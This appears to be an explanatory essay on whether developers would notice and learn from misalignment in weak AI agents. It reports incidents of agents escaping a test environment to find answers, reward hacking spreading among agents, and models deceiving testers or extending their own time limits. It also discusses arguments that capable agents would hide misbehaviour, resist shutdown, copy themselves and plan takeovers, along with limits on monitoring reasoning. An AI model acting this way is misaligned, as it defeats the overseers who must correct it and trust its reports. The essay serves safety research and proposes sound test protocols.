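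A model that knows about tests can still fail in an obvious way. InternetUA also mentions that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. The agents could not have thought to look for the answers without knowing that evaluations have them.

Language models can also learn a cheat by reading about it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before their teammates had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record to copy from, compared with 32% of those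 that had seen an empty record.

An agent-first system without language would have to discover a cheat through its own actions or by watching another agent, since it couldn't learn one from a teammate's report. Developers could look for those attempts. This is the system's clearest advantage for early warning, but it lasts only until the system learns about its observers.

### Reasoning that people can read

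Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues call this a unique opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave, but warn that the opportunity is fragile and that some misbehaviour goes undetected.

Reading the chain of thought can even show that a model passed a safety test by luck. One of the gridworlds has a tile that may shut the agent down, and a safe agent shouldn't try to avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a hidden safety score of about 41, close to the maximum. The score alone would have suggested that the model accepted being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Langosco and colleagues had no such text from their CoinRun agent,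 so they had to move the coin to find out what goal the agent was pursuing.

Outsiders often can't read a model's written reasoning in full, because companies release only summaries of it or nothing at all for most of the frontier models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied. The reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that better pretraining makes OpenAI's models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what the reasoning contains. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

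The AI Security Institute reached a similar view by testing models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

An agent-first system might never have readable reasoning in the first place. MuZero's internal states, for example, would mean nothing to a person. Its developers could record which moves it considered and what value it gave each one. That record would be informative in chess, but much less so for an agent with millions of possible actions and plans that last for weeks.

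Developers could improve on this by choosing a world model like Dreamer's. They could then watch some of the futures the agent imagined, as Ha and Schmidhuber could with the Doom fireballs. An imagined future might show a disabled camera, but it wouldn't show whether the agent wanted the camera disabled or merely expected it to break. Developers would have to compare many plans to find out.

### How many people would notice

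A large user base can reveal rare failures that laboratory tests miss. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI does something alarming once in 100,000 tasks. A laboratory that watches 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Users who give the AI ten million tasks would run into it about 100 times, and if only one in twenty noticed and complained, the developers would get five reports.

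Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public sources such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the incidents. About 79% described negligible or minor harm, and 121 (3.4%) described severe harm. Only 217 were about reward hacking, compared with 622 about destructive actions. This may be partly because users notice a deleted folder sooner than a result that only looks correct.

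The Redwood Research post shows what an outsider can add. Its author found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much more misaligned in use than Anthropic's published descriptions suggested, partly because the author used them so differently. The author gives about a 70% chance that problems like these will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work, but expects similar misalignment to persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about whether the work is good. More users wouldn't help much there, because they would have the same difficulty judging the work.

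If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AGI would have almost no outside users, its developers would choose most of its tests, which would tend to miss problems the developers hadn't thought of. Public use might expose more failures, but it would also give a badly understood agent far more opportunities to do harm.

### Where an agent-first system would be easier to catch

| Point of comparison | Language models in 2026 | Agent-first system in its weak stage | Easier to catch |
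|---|---|---|---|
| Crudeness of failures | From loops in a grid to polished reports of unfinished work | Mostly crude, and probably frequent | Agent-first system |
| Knowledge of tests and observers | There before training on goals begins | Little, unless developers supply it | Agent-first system |
| Readable reasoning | Often, but becoming less reliable | Probably none, though some designs could show imagined scenes | Language model |
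| People who could notice | A very large number of users | Mostly laboratory staff | Language model |

Early on, misalignment would probably be easier to notice in an agent-first system than in a language model. Developers can see an agent circling a lagoon instead of finishing the race without reading a chain of thought, and when a failure happens in most runs, a few attentive developers can find it without a million users.

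The comparison would change as the agent improved. Once its failures were rare or subtle and it knew something about its observers, developers would most want readable reasoning and many outside users, but they would probably have neither. An equally capable language model might be better at deceiving them, but it would also leave more evidence. A hybrid could have both disadvantages if it inherited a language model's knowledge of people and planned in numbers that nobody could read.

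## Judging whether developers would learn from what they saw

Developers could catch an agent-first system misbehaving early and still draw the wrong conclusion. They usually look for a fix, and once the agent behaves well again, they have little reason to keep investigating.

### The debugging loop

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes illustrates the debugging loop with the CoastRunners boat. After seeing the trained agent go in circles, developers could turn it off, change the setup and train it again. They could add waypoints along the course to the reward function, or delete the green blocks the boat was hitting. Either change might get the boat racing, and a developer who looked only at the finished boat might not see any difference. But waypoints bring the score closer to what the designers wanted, while deleting the blocks leaves the scoring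 rule alone, so the same rule could fail in the next game that has something to hit.

Byrnes thinks the loop is a great approach today and will remain one for a while. It is how researchers like Silver and Sutton get impressive results from reinforcement learning although nobody has solved specification gaming. But he expects it to fail eventually, and irreversibly. An agent that is good at planning in the real world plans for things that might go wrong, including developers shutting it down or editing it if it misbehaves. Byrnes compares this to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. The agent might plan to keep the programmers from noticing anything while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere.

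The loop can also miss such an agent because developers stop when they see nothing wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each repair of a weak agent corrects its goal 90% of the time, leaves a visible fault 8% of the time and leaves a hidden fault 2% of the time. If the developers keep repairing until the behaviour looks right, about 2% of their finished agents (2 in 92) have a hidden fault. If the figures for a stronger agent are 60%, 10% and 30%, a third of the finished agents have a hidden fault. In both cases, the developers would see a few failures, fix them and end up with agents whose behaviour looks right.

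Byrnes allows that warning signs might come first, such as an AI that tries to conceal dangerous behaviour and fails. He expects the loop to suppress them, after which everyone would congratulate themselves and go back to making money. As evidence, he points to how little alarm followed the death threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the deceptiveness of o3.

One reader asked whether companies would have to solve reward hacking anyway to reach extreme capabilities, which would give them tools for alignment. Byrnes replied that he expected the ordinary loop to deal with o3's dishonesty very soon, without new ideas. He reasoned that if a model can learn that reaching the right answer to a maths problem is good, it can learn in the same way that flagrant lying is bad. The record since then is mixed. Gray Swan's tests found that some models rarely cheat and others cheat often, but the tests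 can't show what a model would do in situations where they wouldn't detect cheating.

### Fewer accidents, more confidence

Bostrom describes how a whole society could make the same mistake. In his scenario, AI systems gradually take over trains, cars, industrial robots and military vehicles. Most of this goes well, but a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the AIs. Some people call for tighter regulation, and others for smarter systems that would make fewer tragic mistakes. As the systems get smarter, cars crash less and drones hit fewer bystanders. People conclude from this good data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

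Then a research group makes progress on general machine intelligence. Anyone who objects is at a disadvantage, because earlier alarmists were wrong and large industries and scientific careers depend on the technology. The group also has its own sandbox results, which, after some further adjustments, are as good as they could be. Bostrom explains the disaster that follows by saying that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

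The accidents in this story come from poor judgement, like a robot falling over while it learns to walk. A drop in the accident rate therefore shows that the systems are becoming more competent, but it is almost no evidence about what a competent system would try to do. Developers could avoid confusing the two by recording failures caused by incompetence separately from failures caused by bad goals. If every early accident came from incompetence, they would know that they had not yet tested the systems' goals at all.

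Something similar happened on a small scale to Shapira, who worries a lot about AI. In the *Doom Debates* interview, he told Byrnes that using the coding agent Claude Code had made him sympathize more with people who aren't very worried. Claude Code did tasks that would have taken him a weekend, then stopped and waited for the next command. He was losing his expectation that even an AI told to make a cup of coffee might try to reshape the world. He called this a slight but significant update, and he didn't think the good behaviour would last forever.

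Shapira had a reason to update, since even Byrnes mostly thinks language models are as nice as they seem. But Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to have a very different disposition. If he is right, years of good experience with language models could lead developers to trust an agent-first system without evidence that it is trustworthy.

### Raising an infant machine

Other researchers expect developers to learn much more from early systems. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argue that even a childlike intelligence needs more knowledge than anyone could write down by hand. They therefore expect a general AI to start as the kind of "child" machine Alan Turing suggested in 1950, with little knowledge, and to learn in an environment its makers choose.

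A common objection to confining an AI is that it could charm its jailers into releasing it, or hide how intelligent it was. Bieger and colleagues reply that a baby-like system could do neither. They think developers would easily notice if it was radically improving itself, acquiring resources or learning about warfare. They add that even the boldest predictions don't involve an AI going from harmless to existentially threatening in a single step, so people would have a chance to intervene. Ten years later, Byrnes came close to predicting such a step when he declined to rule out that a single training run could take an AI from irrelevance to superintelligence.

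They are probably right that an infant machine couldn't hide anything deliberately. Their proposal to use this period to educate the machine is less convincing. They want to show it peaceful ways to reach its goals and teach it the value of relationships and the risks of aggression. But an agent that avoids aggression because it is risky has no reason to avoid it once the risk is gone. Byrnes makes a similar point about psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about other people and taught at least one of them to fake empathy better. He adds that appeals to self-interest, especially the wish to stay out of prison, seem to make some destructive people less destructive. A lesson about risk might similarly work on a machine for as long as people could punish it.

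*Safe Baby AGI* also argues that nobody can predict the medium- or long-term behaviour of an adaptive system in a complex environment, even from its full source code, because so much depends on what the system experiences. Bieger and colleagues conclude that researchers have to study running systems. That seems right, but the same reasoning means that good behaviour in the infant stage is a poor guide to how the adult will behave, because the adult will have had many more experiences.

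Their stopping rule is that developers should let the AI develop only as far as they are comfortable with. The researchers in Bostrom's story are entirely comfortable, so the rule would not have stopped them.

### Waiting for the systems themselves

Dileep George co-founded the AI companies Numenta and Vicarious and moved to DeepMind in 2022. Like Byrnes, he thinks the learning algorithm of the human cortex may be the key to general AI, and he is trying to understand how it works. In a podcast interview, he suggested that AGI will develop gradually, and that people will notice problems as they come up and adapt. Byrnes wrote a long reply urging researchers to learn how to give such an AI good motives before they learn how to build one.

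Byrnes's reply is partly about speed, but he also doubts that people would use the time well. After an AGI caused a small problem, they might say that AGI causes only small problems, and proudly introduce fixes that would never work on a larger one. His example is early 2020, when COVID cases were growing along a predictable exponential curve and pundits mocked the concern by comparing the deaths so far with deaths from flu. Governments can also make a visible emergency worse. He says that five years earlier he would not have predicted that the US government would stop scientists from testing people for a new pandemic virus.

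Byrnes's most important objection is that "gradually-increasing danger need not look like gradually-worsening problems". He calls this the King Lear problem, after the king whose elder daughters flattered him until he had given them his power. Countries sometimes suffer a military coup without a series of gradually stronger attempts first, because people who plan a coup often wait until they expect to succeed. Byrnes expects competent misaligned AIs to do the same.

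This argument is strong for the stage when an agent can already wait, but weaker for the years before that, when George could learn a good deal from systems that can't. Christiano is more hopeful than Byrnes about those years. He thinks researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory beforehand and measure whether their remedies work. If deceptive alignment is a real problem, he thinks there is a better than even chance that they can study it the same way. Byrnes worries that even when researchers have AGIs to test on, they still won't know whether some approaches to alignment work.

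### Foolish AIs that strike too early

People sometimes attempt hopeless coups, and the blogger titotal argues that AIs would too, because high intelligence doesn't prevent foolishness. An AI plotting a takeover would have to estimate how long it needed to prepare, which is extremely hard to get right. The most overconfident AI would attack first, fail and alert everybody to the others.

In titotal's simplest simulation, a thousand AIs each need ten years to prepare for a likely victory. Their separate estimates of this time average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, far too early to succeed. A single AI has only about a 0.6% chance of attacking within five years, half the time it needs. With n AIs, the chance that at least one attacks that early is 1 − (1 − 0.006)ⁿ. The results below use the unrounded figure.

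| Number of AIs estimating independently | Chance of an attack in the first five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

The word "independently" is crucial because a thousand copies of one agent would probably make much the same estimate. The result would then be closer to the top row than the bottom one. The argument works best in a world with many developers and many designs. It fails if AIs improve quickly and the early ones aren't too far off in their estimates. In titotal's fifty-year version, early AIs needed a century to prepare, the last ones needed a year, and a well-prepared late AI attacked first.

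In titotal's view, even a fairly small attack would provoke a strong reaction. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for twenty years, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades. A laughably bad first attack might lull people into thinking there was no threat, but titotal can't imagine them ignoring a series of increasingly strong attacks.

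Unlike a boat going in circles, such an attack would come from an agent that had already plotted in secret. It could therefore alert people after the weak stage was over, but it would do much more harm. An event can also be alarming without being informative. In one of titotal's examples, a military drone mistakes paintball players for soldiers and bombs them. The public might demand a ban, even though the drone had exactly the goal its designers intended.

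### Warnings that people get used to

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a failure would shock the world into action. In *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe a problem they name after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, before the technology justifies it, and other people correctly dismiss it. When the technology improves, the issue is hard to raise again because everyone has learned to see it as silly.

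Yudkowsky and Soares list signs that people once said would count as warnings. Bing's chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear codes, o1 and Claude deceived the researchers testing them, and a system from Sakana AI tried to edit its own code to give itself more time for a task. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these were small incidents with weak AIs, and that nobody knows whether the models were really scheming or role-playing. But they say the world did nothing in response.

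Yudkowsky and Soares's best example of a misguided response concerns claims of consciousness. In fiction, a machine's claim to have feelings is a momentous event. When real models made such claims, Anthropic and OpenAI instructed them not to assert definitively that they were or weren't conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think those models were conscious, but they object that the companies changed what the models would say without addressing the underlying question. Byrnes expects the debugging loop to treat signs of misalignment the same way.

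"Nothing" is now too strong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees had asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. His headline placed these pleas after "the warning shots". The people nearest to the technology evidently hadn't become indifferent. But asking a government for help with slowing down is much less than slowing down, and it suggests that the employees didn't think their companies could manage it alone.

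Researchers' experience with reinforcement-learning agents could make them more or less likely to learn from early misalignment in agent-first AI. They have laughed at such agents for decades, so they might laugh at the first one that cheats on purpose. But they also expect these agents to exploit faulty rewards and know what to look for, while the people who first met a threatening chatbot mostly did not.

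### Language models as observers

Developers of an agent-first system could use language models, which earlier researchers lacked, to go through thousands of hours of recordings, mark anything odd and suggest tests that nobody on the team had thought of. This should work best while the agent is weak. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that overseers who can tell from a transcript whether there is a problem can find the fault, fix it and check again. They can't reliably do that with a system smarter than they are, because its faults may be too subtle for them. A weak agent in a simulator is well within what both people and current language models can understand.

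In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects language models to remain productivity aids, like a search engine or a programming tool, rather than become independent researchers. Their progress in automating AI research since 2025 suggests he underestimated them. His doubts about having a weaker AI supervise a stronger one don't depend on that estimate. He imagines an AI that has spent six months working out the strategy for a new company. A weaker AI that checks one decision in a thousand would lack the background knowledge behind that decision, so checking it properly would be nearly as much work as repeating the whole project. The supervisor would also have to learn the stronger AI's new ideas, and he thinks this could change the supervisor's goals.

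Developers might instead ask the agent-first systems for help. Byrnes thinks any system good enough to contribute to alignment research would find it far easier to invent superintelligence. The systems would also care more about impressing the developers than solving the problem, and people are often impressed by wrong ideas about alignment.

In a more optimistic argument, oversight works like mathematical induction. Starting with today's well-behaved language models, each aligned model supervises one that is only slightly more capable, which then supervises the next. This is plausible as long as each step is small. But moving from language models to an agent that learns in a completely different way might not be a small step, even if the new agent was less capable at first.

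Many AI reviewers may also miss the same failures. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems that share weights, data and training methods may make more correlated errors than people do. If three reviewers each miss 10% of an agent's failures and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of the failures get past all three. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, nearly 10% may. The paper also predicts that optimization pressure will concentrate automated researchers' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Developers would therefore do better with a few different models and some people than with a thousand copies of the best model. They would also have to keep the reviewers' verdicts out of the agent's reward, or the agent would learn in training what the reviewers miss.

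### Getting information from a weak agent

The failures already on record suggest what a test protocol for weak agents should include.

Before developers repair a failure, they should save a copy of the agent, its reward, its environment and the recordings. They should also note how often the failure occurred and whether the agent was clumsy or was competently pursuing something they didn't want. If someone discovers a subtle fault a year later, the team can check the saved agents to find out when it began.

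They should also **record how they found each failure**, whether by watching, from a suspicious score, through a separate measurement or by accident. Two teams that search the same agents independently can estimate how many failures both have missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds *a* failures, the other finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the estimated total is *ab/c*. Suppose the teams find 20 and 15, with 12 on both lists. The estimate is then 25, and the teams have found 23. If only 4 are on both lists, the estimate is 75, and they have found 31. The method assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. A failure that the agent hides from both teams would appear on neither list, so the true total could be higher.

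After a repair, developers should test the agent in changed settings. A boat with a new waypoint reward, for example, should face unfamiliar courses with other things to hit. In half of these tests, the agent should see whatever it has learned to associate with correction, such as a supervisor, and in the other half it should see no sign of it. The developers should record both halves in a way the agent can't detect, and never train on the results. They also need many tests, because an agent that behaves well in all of 300 unsupervised episodes could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

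To compare sizes, developers would train small, medium and large agents on the same rewards, including some they know to be faulty. Before training each larger agent, they should write down how they expect it to fail. In the traffic experiment by Pan and colleagues, anyone who predicted from the small agents would have been wrong about the merging car, and would have found out in a simulator.

Finally, they should **specify in advance which results would halt scaling**, and give the decision to someone outside the project. Scaling might stop if the agent misbehaves more often when it sees no sign of a supervisor, if the two teams' lists imply that the teams are missing more than a fifth of the failures, or if a larger agent does something serious that no smaller one did. The researchers in Bostrom's scenario made adjustments until their test results were excellent. Under a rule like this,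 the results from before the adjustments would count too.

Each step could produce evidence for or against the forecast that agent-first systems give useful early warning.

| Step | Result that supports the forecast | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Log before repairing | Weak agents often pursue a recognizable wrong goal | Weak agents are merely clumsy, and wrong goals first appear in strong ones |
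| Record how each failure was found | People find most failures by watching, and the two lists overlap heavily | Most discoveries are accidental, and the lists hardly overlap |
| Vary settings and observation | Remaining faults show in new settings, with or without signs of a supervisor | Faults show only when there is no sign of a supervisor |
| Compare sizes | Small agents show a milder or rarer version of the large agents' failures | Large agents fail in ways that nobody could predict from small ones |
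| Fix a halting rule | A bad result triggers the rule, and the team stops until it understands the cause | The team reinterprets the rule and carries on |

Developers might also find no failures, and they would not know whether the agent had a good goal or the tests were too easy. They could find out how sensitive their tests are by secretly including some agents that colleagues had trained to pursue a wrong goal. A clean result for the real agent would be fairly reassuring if the testers caught 19 out of 20 of these, but would mean very little if they caught only 5. Even catching all 20 would show only that the tests can detect the kinds of wrong goal that somebody had thought to plant.
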